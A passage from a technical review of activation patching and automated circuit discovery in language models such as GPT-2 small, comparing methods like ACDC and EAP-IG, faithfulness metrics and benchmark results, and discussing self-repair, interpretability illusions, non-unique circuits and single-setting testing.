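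The table gives the cost of scoring every edge for one pair of prompts, with GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges as the example.

| Method | Passes needed | In GPT-2 small |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Path patching | Two forward to save activations, then two forward per path | About 65,000 if applied to every edge |
| ACDC | Two forward, then up to one forward per edge | About 32,500 |
| EAP | Two forward, one backward | 3 |
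| EAP-IG with K steps | About K + 2 forward, K backward | About 12 with K = 5 |

Exact patching is still practical for a small graph. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) patched each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B separately, which took 97 minutes on their slowest task.

The evidence conflicts on how much accuracy the faster methods lose. Syed and colleagues measured how well each method recovered circuits that researchers had found by hand, though they acknowledged that those circuits were imperfect. EAP beat ACDC on two of three tasks, but running ACDC on the edges EAP had kept worked better than EAP alone. Makou and colleagues instead measured how well the circuits performed. On their copying task, in models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size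 kept only 2–15%. A method can therefore rank many of the right edges highly and still omit some that a small circuit needs to work.

### From scores to a subgraph

Most methods average each edge's score over all the prompts in the dataset. A common rule, which Rai and colleagues describe, is then to keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that preserves at least 80% of the behaviour on held-out prompts. The search also removes any edge if nothing feeds into it or nothing uses its output. Some methods rank components instead and keep every edge of a selected component.

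Averaging scores across prompts treats every prompt as an example of the same computation, so it can merge distinct mechanisms into one circuit. It can also hide an edge that raises the logit difference on some prompts and lowers it on others. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition entry that resampled the training prompts many times and discarded edges whose average score kept changing sign.

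Researchers must also decide whether to rank edges by signed score or by absolute size. Ranking by absolute size includes components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers, while ranking by signed score adds them last. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two rankings using exact patching of heads on five tasks in three models. The signed ranking had the higher average faithfulness, 0.59 against 0.50, on a scale that weights small circuits more heavily and gives no credit for exceeding the full model. But a description of everything the model does on the task has to include the negative heads.

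Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extract a circuit for each prompt from its top-scoring 10% of heads and MLP blocks, then keep the components that appear in at least half of these circuits, rather than averaging scores. They compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap (Jaccard index) of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of scoring method can therefore affect which components are in a circuit more than the choice of task does. *CircuitKIT* (2026) makes it easier to compare several methods on one task by putting thirteen discovery algorithms and six diagnostics in a single software library.

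### Keeping token positions apart

Standard EAP also adds up an edge's scores across token positions. If an edge scores 100 at one position and −100 at another, the total is zero and the edge drops out of the circuit. An edge with a small effect at every position can outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) measured both problems on IOI in GPT-2 small. It ranked the edges once with positive and negative scores allowed to cancel across positions, and once with absolute values to prevent this. About 17% of the edges in the top 1% differed between the two rankings, compared with about 4% when only the sample of prompts changed. A similar comparison for the many-small-effects problem gave almost the same figures.

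Position-aware EAP gives each component a separate node at every position. To score the information that attention moves from one position to another, it replaces the key or value at a single earlier position, or the query at the current one, recomputes the head's output, and multiplies the change by the gradient at that output. The resulting circuit can include a head at the second "John" and leave it out everywhere else. On Greater-Than, position-aware circuits reached the same faithfulness as standard ones with far fewer edges, counting an edge once for each position at which it is active.

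Prompts of different lengths don't line up position by position, so Haklay and colleagues divide them into labelled spans, using a set of labels they call a schema. For example, "War" and "Black Plague" can both fill the span labelled "subject". The method adds up the scores within each span and then averages over prompts. A language model can write the schema. When it was also given the tokens that most affected the studied model's output, the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human-written schemas.

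Every prompt must have its spans in the same order, which makes it harder to compare settings. If the spans are labelled "indirect object" and "subject", "Mary and John" and "John and Mary" need different schemas, and the method can't evaluate them together. Labelling the spans "first name" and "second name" would solve the ordering problem, but would mix the scores for the indirect object with those for the subject.

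### Testing the circuit

The usual test patches corrupted activations into every edge outside the circuit and computes faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)).

Here m is the average logit difference, C is the circuit, G is the full model, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with everything patched. In the earlier IOI example, the full model scored 3.0 on the clean prompt, and patching everything gives the corrupted run's score, −1.0. If the circuit scores 2.0, its faithfulness is (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.75. Some papers instead divide m(C) by m(G), as Wang and colleagues did to get their 87%. On that measure, the same circuit would score 0.67.

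Faithfulness, f, can be above 1 or below 0. A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers may favour "Mary" more strongly than the full model does. If it scores 4.0, its faithfulness is 1.25. A circuit that scores −1.7 favours "John" even more strongly than the fully corrupted model does, and its faithfulness is about −0.18. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Rai and colleagues found that a circuit identified on addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box.

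A small denominator can also produce extreme values. If the full model scores 0.1 on a prompt and the empty circuit scores −0.1, the denominator is 0.2, so a circuit that misses the full model's score by 0.3 has a faithfulness error of 1.5. Wu and colleagues found that the worst scores on individual prompts tended to occur where the model's own behaviour was weak, and often didn't reflect a defect in the circuit. Averaging m over the dataset before dividing reduces this problem but can hide prompts on which the circuit fails.

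Faithfulness also depends on how the researcher removes the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders retested published circuits, including the one for IOI, while varying whether they knocked out whole components or single edges, whether they substituted average activations or those from another prompt, and whether they intervened at every token position. These seemingly minor changes shifted the scores substantially. One reason is that activations from another IOI prompt still carry information the two prompts share, such as the need for a name, so the circuit may have less to compute than it would with average activations. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also describes the ablation.

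*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) introduces statistical tests of whether a circuit performs as well as the full model, whether the behaviour disappears when the circuit is removed, and whether the circuit contains any edges it doesn't need. Two circuits that programmers had built into small models met these standards. The four that researchers had discovered in trained models, including IOI and Greater-Than, met them only to varying degrees. A circuit can therefore recover most of a behaviour while missing part of the mechanism or including edges it doesn't need.

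### How the methods rank

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares discovery methods on the same tasks. Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice questions, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. The hidden test set for IOI uses names and objects that don't appear in the public prompts. Each method produces circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the graph upwards, and MIB plots their faithfulness against size. One summary score, CPR, is the area under this curve, so higher is better. The other, CMD, is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, so lower is better. Circuits that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of about 1 and a CMD of 0.

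In the November 2025 competition, an entry that averaged the scores of four methods had the best CPR for IOI in GPT-2 small, at 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. The entry that discarded edges with unstable signs did especially well on CMD, with 0.02 for GPT-2 small and 0.01 for Qwen-2.5. Methods that did well in one model didn't always do well in another. Arad and colleagues report that a method for scoring whole paths also had a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small, but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5.

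*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) introduced MAttr, which by September 2026 led the official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. MAttr learns a ranking of components or edges by gradient descent. At each training step, it picks a random circuit size, keeps roughly that many of the top-ranked parts, blends corrupted activations into the rest, and adjusts the ranking to increase the logit difference.

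A CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits' preference for the right answer was, on average over circuit sizes, several times as strong as the full model's. Arora and colleagues themselves list CPR's lack of an upper limit and the large weight it gives to big circuits as flaws. Vaidyanathan and colleagues developed JuntaLearner, which patches whole sets of components at once and learns which sets do the most damage to the behaviour. They found that most of MAttr's lead over JuntaLearner in CPR came from faithfulness above 1. They also summed 1 − CMD over MIB's twelve combinations of model and task, and got 9.1 out of a possible 12 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for MAttr. This comparison used MAttr's published circuits of whole components on the public test prompts, whereas its leaderboard entry selects edges. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues capped faithfulness at 1 and gave small circuits more weight,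 MAttr came out ahead because its circuits recovered the behaviour at smaller sizes.

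## What can patching get wrong within a single setting?

A circuit can rank high on a benchmark like MIB and still misrepresent how the model works, even on the prompts used to find it. Some of these errors come from patching, and others from the search that turns scores into a circuit. Testing the circuit in a second setting exposes only some of them.

### Interactions between two heads

Circuit descriptions usually assume that a head's effect, measured by patching that head alone, stays the same after an earlier head changes. For example, if patching a name mover changes the logit difference by 0.5, the head is assumed to still contribute 0.5 after that change. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan) explains why patching one head at a time generally can't test this assumption.

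Suppose we represent the output of an earlier head by one number, a, and the output of a later head that reads it by another, b. The later head computes b = 2a, so on the clean prompt, where a = 1, b = 2. If we patch the earlier head, the later one recomputes, so we only reach points on the line b = 2a. If we patch the later head, the earlier one keeps its clean value, so we only reach points on the line a = 1. Two possible formulas for the logit difference are a + b and a + b + (a − 1)(b − 2a). The extra term is zero on both lines, so patching either head alone can't distinguish the two formulas.

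| Intervention | a, b | a + b | With the extra term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1, 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch the earlier head to 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch the later head to 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch the earlier head to 0, hold the later one at 2 | 0, 2 | 2 | 0 |

No single-head patch can tell these formulas apart, however many replacement values we try. A cubic polynomial in two heads' outputs has ten coefficients, and when the connection is linear, single-head patches determine only seven independent combinations of them. The problem grows with the number of heads. With five, the patches determine 16 of 56 combinations, leaving 71.4% undetermined. Other connections leave less undetermined. If the first output reaches the second through a normalisation step, only terms of degree five or more can vanish on both curves, and if it passes through a softmax, no polynomial term can.

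Real connections are never exactly linear, so Kadu and colleagues also examined 185 runs, each with a pair of attention-layer outputs, in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models. Single-site patching could detect every cubic term to some degree in every run, but it only weakly constrained the interaction that the connection predicts. In 171 of the runs, the mean square of that interaction term was more than ten times as large when both outputs were patched together as when they were patched separately. These figures describe how visible the interaction would be if a model had one, but don't show that any of the models does.

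The researchers ran the missing interventions on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. They measured the effect of replacing a name mover's output with an S-inhibition head changed, and again with that head clean. In the median run, the two effects differed by 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect (root mean square over the tested states), though the largest difference within a run had a median of 17.4%. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts also found small differences in all eight templates. A planned comparison with heads from outside the circuit failed because most of the control differences were too close to numerical noise. The results give some support for reusing the name mover's score, but only with respect to how the two outputs combine. The experiment fixed the name mover's output, so it did not test how the S-inhibition heads change that output.

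A second setting could expose a hidden interaction, though somewhat by luck. If the clean value of a there is 3, patching the later head leaves a at 3, where the extra term is no longer zero. Another prompt from the original setting would work as well if its clean value of a differed enough. But a researcher who sees a head's effect change between settings may attribute the change to the setting, even though the same formula holds in both. Running the missing interventions is more direct and takes two extra readouts per tested state.

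### Backup heads

The backup name movers are an extreme case of interaction. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three regular name movers from GPT-2 small, and the logit difference on IOI fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. This gives the three heads a necessity score of just 11%, although they are the main heads that write the answer. The eight backup heads had roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the name movers but froze the backups at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, for a total loss of 0.85 rather than 0.28. Compensation by the backups had therefore hidden about two thirds of the loss.

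This behaviour, known as self-repair, also occurs outside IOI. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was ablated, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and might have encouraged redundancy. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured self-repair head by head in several models on ordinary text. Many heads in later layers showed it, but the compensation was incomplete and noisy, so no standard factor can correct a necessity score for it.

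The backups' own scores are misleading too. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head in every single-component measurement of the intact model. Their method removes the known heads first, then ranks every other head by how much its ablation effect grows. A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model. The figure dropped to about 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the method responds to which heads are missing, not only to the amount of damage. However, the method needs a set of known heads to start from. In twelve tests that didn't rely on the known backups, its ranking also correlated only weakly with directly measured repair (0.12 on average).

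A model can compensate for missing name movers in at least two ways without any part that detects damage, although the term "backup" suggests a part that switches on after a failure. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes negative heads from backup heads. Negative heads lower the logit of a name the model is already about to predict. Without the name movers, there is less of a prediction to suppress, so the negative heads lower the right answer's logit less. Backup heads normally attend less to the right name because of what the name movers write, and attend to it more when that signal disappears.

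Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, take this idea further. They asked four models whether a statement was true or false, and moved the neurons that carried the answer gradually from their clean values towards their values on a matched statement with the opposite answer. If a later component were a true backup, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. Instead it usually changed along a straight line:

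contribution = own part + γ × (strength of the original signal).

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. This suggests that most apparent repair is opposition that was already present and weakens with the signal. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted responses at intermediate strengths with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted the law, all with negative slopes, but the other three didn't. The detailed evidence also comes from only one true-or-false task.

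On either account, a necessity score mixes what the removed head did with how the rest of the model responds to its removal. Ablating heads in groups, or freezing the later heads, separates the two on the original prompts. Testing in a second setting doesn't separate them well. If the same backup heads compensate there, the score will be misleadingly low again, and if they don't, the name movers will look far more necessary even though they do the same thing in both settings.

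### Routes that the model doesn't use

One component can carry several kinds of information, so researchers also patch along a single direction, replacing only the activation's projection onto that direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS), from Geiger and colleagues, uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching changes the output as intended. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can succeed through a pathway that plays no part in the model's normal computation.

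The smallest example from Makelov and colleagues is a network that copies a number x to its output. It has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first, which they call disconnected, varies with x but isn't connected to the output. The second, which they call dormant, is connected but always zero.

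We now patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected and dormant units. The hidden values are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). They differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had replaced the third unit, which still holds 1. Because the disconnected unit differs between the two runs, the patch changes the dormant unit to a value it doesn't reach on any input.

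Something similar happens in GPT-2 small. The MLP block in layer 8 sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but it isn't part of the circuit Wang and colleagues described. Makelov and colleagues patched between prompts with the names in opposite orders. Patching the whole block increased the logit difference by 8%, while patching one direction found by DAS reduced it by 46.7%. The block multiplies 3,072 hidden values by a matrix to get 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on anything later. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Doing the same to a DAS direction in the residual stream, where the circuit should carry this signal, only lowered the effect from 140.7% to 127.5%.

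In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) deny that this is an illusion. One of their objections is that testing a direction by removing its ineffective part can reject a correct direction. In the small network, they apply this test to the third unit itself. The removal leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that gives 1.8 instead of 5.

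This result depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Patching along a direction requires projecting on a vector of length 1, and with (0, 2, 1)/√5 the output is 5, so the correct direction passes. Wu, Geiger and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss larger, but here it makes the loss smaller. The example still doesn't show that the test works, because the misleading direction passes too. Only one direction in this network affects the output, so the misleading direction leaves the same vector behind.

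Wu, Geiger and colleagues have a more serious objection to the IOI result. The patch in the MLP block changed the model's answer in just 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything, and they point out that a logit difference can halve without changing a single prediction. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so one that reliably shifts half of the logit difference is important. The two groups mostly agree about the data. When Wu, Geiger and colleagues repeated the experiment, they got about 4% in the MLP block and 70% in the residual stream. The groups disagree about whether a direction explains the output just because it can control it. A route the model doesn't normally use may be enough for steering, but it can't support a claim about how the model normally chooses "Mary".

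Testing the patch on reworded prompts might not reveal the unused route. The patch should keep working wherever the disconnected part still tracks the order of the names, so success in a second setting could make the wrong explanation look more general. Patching the whole component on the original prompts is a better first check. If patching one direction has a large effect but patching the whole component has none, that is a warning sign.

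### Many circuits that pass the same test

Even if a researcher avoids all these errors and finds a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour perfectly, it may not be the only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and had two hidden layers of three neurons each.

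For every possible subnetwork, they deleted everything outside it and checked whether it still computed XOR. Eighty-five did so without error. They then labelled each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate that fitted its activations, and found an average of 535.8 consistent labellings per circuit. These labellings can describe quite different algorithms. For example, a circuit can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A".

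Starting from the algorithm didn't help. The researchers checked two candidate formulas for XOR with the interchange test from causal abstraction, which requires every swap to have the predicted effect. Both formulas passed in the same network, and there were 159 different ways to place them.

The ambiguity was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search skipped the larger circuits. No network had only one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

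It is hard to know how much of this applies to language models, which nobody can search this way. The XOR networks had far more capacity than their task needed, and a circuit passed the test if it gave the right output. Some of the 85 circuits may also differ in ways few people would care about, like the circuits from repeated extractions in Pythia that did the same computation with different edges. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might shrink at scale, but argue that someone would have to show that it does. They also take seriously the view that several explanations are acceptable if each one predicts and controls the model well enough. That view works only if the explanations give the same predictions.

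A second setting can help here. XOR has only four inputs, apart from small amounts of noise, and all 85 circuits agree on them. But a language model accepts endless prompts outside the IOI templates, and two circuits that agree on the templates may disagree on other prompts. Each new setting can eliminate some candidates, but it can't guarantee that only one will remain. A researcher whose search returned a single circuit won't know how many others would have survived.

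### Variation between prompts

A search might also return a different circuit when it uses different prompts of the same kind. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation throughout the procedure. They first patched every edge in GPT-2 small exactly, one IOI prompt at a time. For a typical edge, the standard deviation of the effect across prompts was about half the mean. With EAP's fast estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

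Averaging over many prompts makes such scores much more precise, but if edges are chosen by a cutoff, a small error can still change which edges are in the circuit. Suppose the cutoff is 0.10, and an edge has a true average score of 0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.11 across prompts. The average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.011, so the edge will fall below the cutoff in about 18% of samples of that size. A graph with tens of thousands of edges can have many edges this close to the cutoff.

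The researchers used a bootstrap to measure the total effect. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all, and ran the search on each dataset. They also ran it on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. The table gives averages over GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

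| What changed between searches | Edge overlap | Circuit error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts resampled with replacement | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Prompts paraphrased | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than paraphrasing them did. This doesn't establish that wording matters less than sampling, because the rows don't cover the same tasks. The researchers didn't paraphrase the prompts for subject–verb agreement. Resampling also leaves out over a third of the distinct prompts on average, so each search has less information.

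The settings of the search can matter even more. On Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues changed how EAP-IG combined scores across prompts and which replacement activations it used. The two resulting circuits had 28 and 10 edges and an overlap of 0.086, which means they shared only three edges. Yet their errors were almost the same (0.19 and 0.20). The difference in size explains part of the low overlap, which would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained the smaller one. The same model's IOI circuits are weaker evidence because all seven versions gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so we can learn little from their instability about circuits that work.

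Scoring methods with lower variance, such as Wu, Tonin and Cevher's CEAP, address part of the problem. Méloux and colleagues recommend that every study also report a bootstrap, with the average overlap between the resulting circuits and the variation in their error, and check whether the result holds under other reasonable search settings. Testing a second setting can't replace these checks, because if the search there returns a different circuit, the researcher needs to know how much the circuits already differed in the first setting before attributing anything to the new wording or language. The bootstrap also has a weakness. Edge overlap counts every edge equally, so it can be low even when the same few important edges appear in every sample's circuit and only the minor ones vary.

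## Why are most circuits tested in only one setting?

Most researchers who find a circuit test it only on the kind of prompt they used to find it. Long calls patching in a single environment the most common current practice. Wu and colleagues write that some earlier studies considered robustness to paraphrasing, but that this is not yet standard. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes most work in the field as ad hoc interpretation of a fixed task and model. These are informed opinions rather than measurements of how common the practice is.

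### What the best-known studies tested

Wang and colleagues filled their fifteen IOI templates with 100 English first names and a short list of common places and objects. Every template introduces two people together, then has one give something to the other (thirteen templates) or say something to the other (two templates), and ends just after "to". The 87% figure for the circuit is an average over the whole set.

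In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) found their circuit with a single template, varying only the noun and the year in prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Datasets for subject–verb agreement contain more templates, but Wu and colleagues point out that circuit studies usually average over them.

The closest thing to an audit of the field is in *Position*, where Lin and Liu (2026) examined whether ten interpretability papers, including the IOI and ACDC papers, stated the assumptions behind their causal claims. None had a section on this, and six discussed the assumptions in part. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and say that the sample can't show how common the problem is. Two coders then checked 30 papers and again found no such section, but they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they would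 have missed one in the body of a paper. Long's description fits the best-known studies, but neither audit recorded how many settings each circuit was tested in, so it is unclear how far the description holds for the rest.

### Prompts that line up

Patching between two prompts requires corresponding words to be at the same positions. Suppose every word and punctuation mark is one token. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the second "John" is token 10. In "Mary and John had lunch at the office. Afterwards John handed an apple to", it is token 11. Copying the activation at position 10 from the first prompt into the second would replace the activation for "Afterwards" with the one for "John". In the French version, "gave" becomes two words ("a donné"), which shifts the tokens after it.

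Templates avoid this problem if the words that fill them have the same number of tokens. Wang and colleagues used only names, places and objects that are one token long. Hanna and colleagues had to leave out every year that is a single token, which removed multiples of 100 and the twentieth century. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "1732" into "17" and "32" but keeps "1700" as one token, so "00" would almost never follow "17" in ordinary text.

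The same constraint affects newer work. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studies how models recover from damaged prompts, including prompts with missing words or added distracting ones. But its patching experiments cover only replaced and misspelled words, and exclude any prompt pair whose token counts differ. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) keeps the token count of every example in a prompt fixed for the same reason.

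Matching the positions may not be enough to patch between languages. Long warns that an activation copied from one language may be unlike anything the model produces in the other, and proposes learned maps to convert it.

But these difficulties only affect patching *between* settings. A researcher can still write aligned pairs in French and run the whole test again on them. Using a single template makes alignment easier, but even position-specific work can cover several templates. Haklay and colleagues note that Wang and colleagues picked out five positions that every IOI template shares: the first mention of each name, the word after the subject's first mention, the subject's second mention, and the end of the prompt.

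### What control leaves out

Researchers also have good scientific reasons to keep prompts similar, since a matched pair isolates one difference and, as Zhang and Nanda argue, helps the model process the corrupted prompt normally.

This control also leaves shared features untested. In the IOI faithfulness test, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of heads outside the circuit with their averages over prompts containing three unrelated names. They averaged separately for each template, because the same position might hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another. The averages erase which name is repeated but keep the template's grammar, so the circuit doesn't have to compute the sentence structure itself. The 87% figure therefore measures how well the circuit picks the name when the averaged heads supply that structure.

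### The cost of another setting

Each extra setting also takes more work. Finding a circuit in each of *k* settings and testing every circuit in every setting requires *k* searches and *k*² faithfulness tests. With ten settings and one pair of prompts in each, ACDC would need about 325,000 forward passes in GPT-2 small for the searches alone. Hanna and colleagues used exact patching with only one template, and still cut their dataset from 10,000 prompts to 490 for computational reasons.

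Limited compute is a weaker reason to test only one setting now that gradient methods are available. EAP-IG with five steps needs about 120 forward and backward passes in total for the same ten searches. Rai and colleagues used it on 32 variants of four tasks, in models of up to eight billion parameters.

The human work is harder to speed up. For each new setting, someone has to check that the model can do the task and that the expected answer is still correct. If the aim is to explain the components as well as list them, each setting also needs its own analysis. Wang and colleagues examined attention patterns and designed experiments for each class of heads, and they would have had to repeat much of this for every new family of prompts.

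### Pooling templates is not a cross-setting test

The usual search returns one circuit per dataset by design, with no step that checks whether the model handles all the prompts in the same way. To show what can go wrong, Rai and colleagues deliberately mixed two tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One was addition, and the other asked which object was in a given box. They ran a search on each task alone and on an equal mixture, then measured each circuit's faithfulness on both tasks:

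| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit can perform the other task, but the mixed circuit performs both well. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 2% in neither. The search had largely combined two circuits into one, which the high faithfulness scores did not reveal.

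Pooling scores across templates can also hide a failure. Suppose a circuit recovers 95% of the logit difference on fourteen IOI templates and none of it on the fifteenth, and the full model does equally well on all of them. The pooled score is 0.95 × 14/15, or about 89%, which is slightly higher than the published IOI circuit's score. Reporting each template separately would show the failure.

If the search used all the templates, the circuit can score well on each one even if they don't share a mechanism. Rai and colleagues' mixed circuit, for example, passes separate tests on addition and on boxes. A stricter check is to find the circuit using only one setting and then test it in another.

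Hanna and colleagues did this on a small scale. They took the circuit from the "lasted from" template, ablated everything else, and measured how much of GPT-2's performance remained on other prompts that call for a larger number:

| New prompt | Performance recovered |
| --- | --- |
| An event "started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" | 98.8% |
| A price "ranges from $1732 to $17" | 88.9% |
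| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17" | 67.8% |

On the list of numbers, the model also used another MLP block and two more attention heads. Adding them to the circuit raised the score to 90.3%. The original three scores average 85%, which is high enough that reporting only the average would have hidden the missing parts.

Hanna and colleagues also tried prompts in which the second year should be *earlier*, such as "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17". GPT-2 still favoured later years, which is wrong for these prompts, and it used the same circuit. They describe these checks as mainly qualitative, and all the prompts still call for a two-digit completion. Even so, the checks are better evidence of the circuit's scope than another thousand prompts from the original template would be. Later studies with more templates have found circuits that barely overlap.

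### Published circuits as answer keys

Benchmarks give researchers another reason to stay with the original prompts. The dataset in *MIB* (2025) has eight altered versions of each IOI prompt, but the circuit track uses only one type. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) explains that the prompt pairs are fixed to keep the evaluation consistent. This makes sense for comparing search methods, because differences in score can't come from differences in prompts. But a method can reach the top of the leaderboard without anyone testing its circuits in a second setting. Even the hidden IOI test set uses new words in the same kind of sentence.

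Using a published explanation as the reference answer can also penalize correct findings. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an AI agent that runs experiments on the components of a known circuit and describes what each one does. They scored its descriptions against those in published studies of six tasks. One study had labelled a head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but the agent didn't consistently find that pattern. When the researchers checked 150 passages of general text, the previous token got the most attention in only 42%. The label may still be right for IOI prompts, but an agent that correctly reported the inconsistency on general text could lose marks for disagreeing with it.

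The agent also wrote prompts such as "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to" to test whether a head worked only with verbs of giving. Many human studies skip this kind of check. The check itself earned no credit, because the score depends only on how well the agent's final description matches the published one.

### Narrow claims and their scope

Testing in one controlled setting is enough to support a claim about that setting. If patching a head reliably changes the answer on one template, then the head matters on that template, whatever happens elsewhere. Wang and colleagues defend their choice of one small task, IOI, by comparing it to the use of model organisms in biology, where detailed work on one species leads to discoveries about others. Later research partly supports the comparison. Wang and colleagues noticed backup heads on a few sentence templates, and the phenomenon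 was shown to be general only when other researchers found similar self-repair on ordinary text.

Whether one setting is enough therefore depends on the aim. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) distinguishes research that describes an individual case from research that seeks general principles. A list of heads may be enough to describe an individual case, but Trott argues that interpretability research mostly seeks general principles and has no theory of when its findings generalise.

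Trott mainly discusses generalising from one model to another, where it is unclear what counts as "the same" head. Two heads might match in their function, position in the network, timing of emergence during training, interactions with other components, or weights. In an experiment on Pythia models trained from different random starting points, heads that attend to the previous token emerged at similar times but not always in similar layers. Testing a circuit across settings within one model is simpler in this respect. Head 9.9 in GPT-2 small is the same head whatever the prompt, so researchers only need to check whether it does the same job.

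In several recent papers, researchers call for more explicit statements of what experiments support. Lin and Liu want anyone who makes a causal claim in a paper to say so, explain what justifies it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and say what would change if the assumptions failed. For activation patching, they list three assumptions: the circuit includes all the causal pathways, patching doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and the metric captures the behaviour of interest. They don't mean the list to be complete, but none of the three concerns the choice of prompts, so a researcher could address them all and still use only one template.

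*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to asking for tests in more than one setting. Its suggested guidelines include testing explanations on held-out kinds of data and, for activation patching, using several prompt distributions and tracking how the results vary. The patching guideline is there because different corrupted prompts give different results, so a researcher might try to meet it with several corruptions of a single template. Lan and colleagues also warn against treating such guidelines as a checklist that proves a study correct. Wu and colleagues make the most direct demand, that any claim about a task's circuit be tested under changes of template.

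Stating the scope of a claim is much easier than extending it. For Greater-Than, a properly scoped claim would name GPT-2 small, the "lasted from the year" template, and the range of years tested, and would give the circuit's score on each of the three other prompts. This would have required no new experiments, because Hanna and colleagues' paper already contains all of this information.

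## Do circuits survive a change of wording, format or position?

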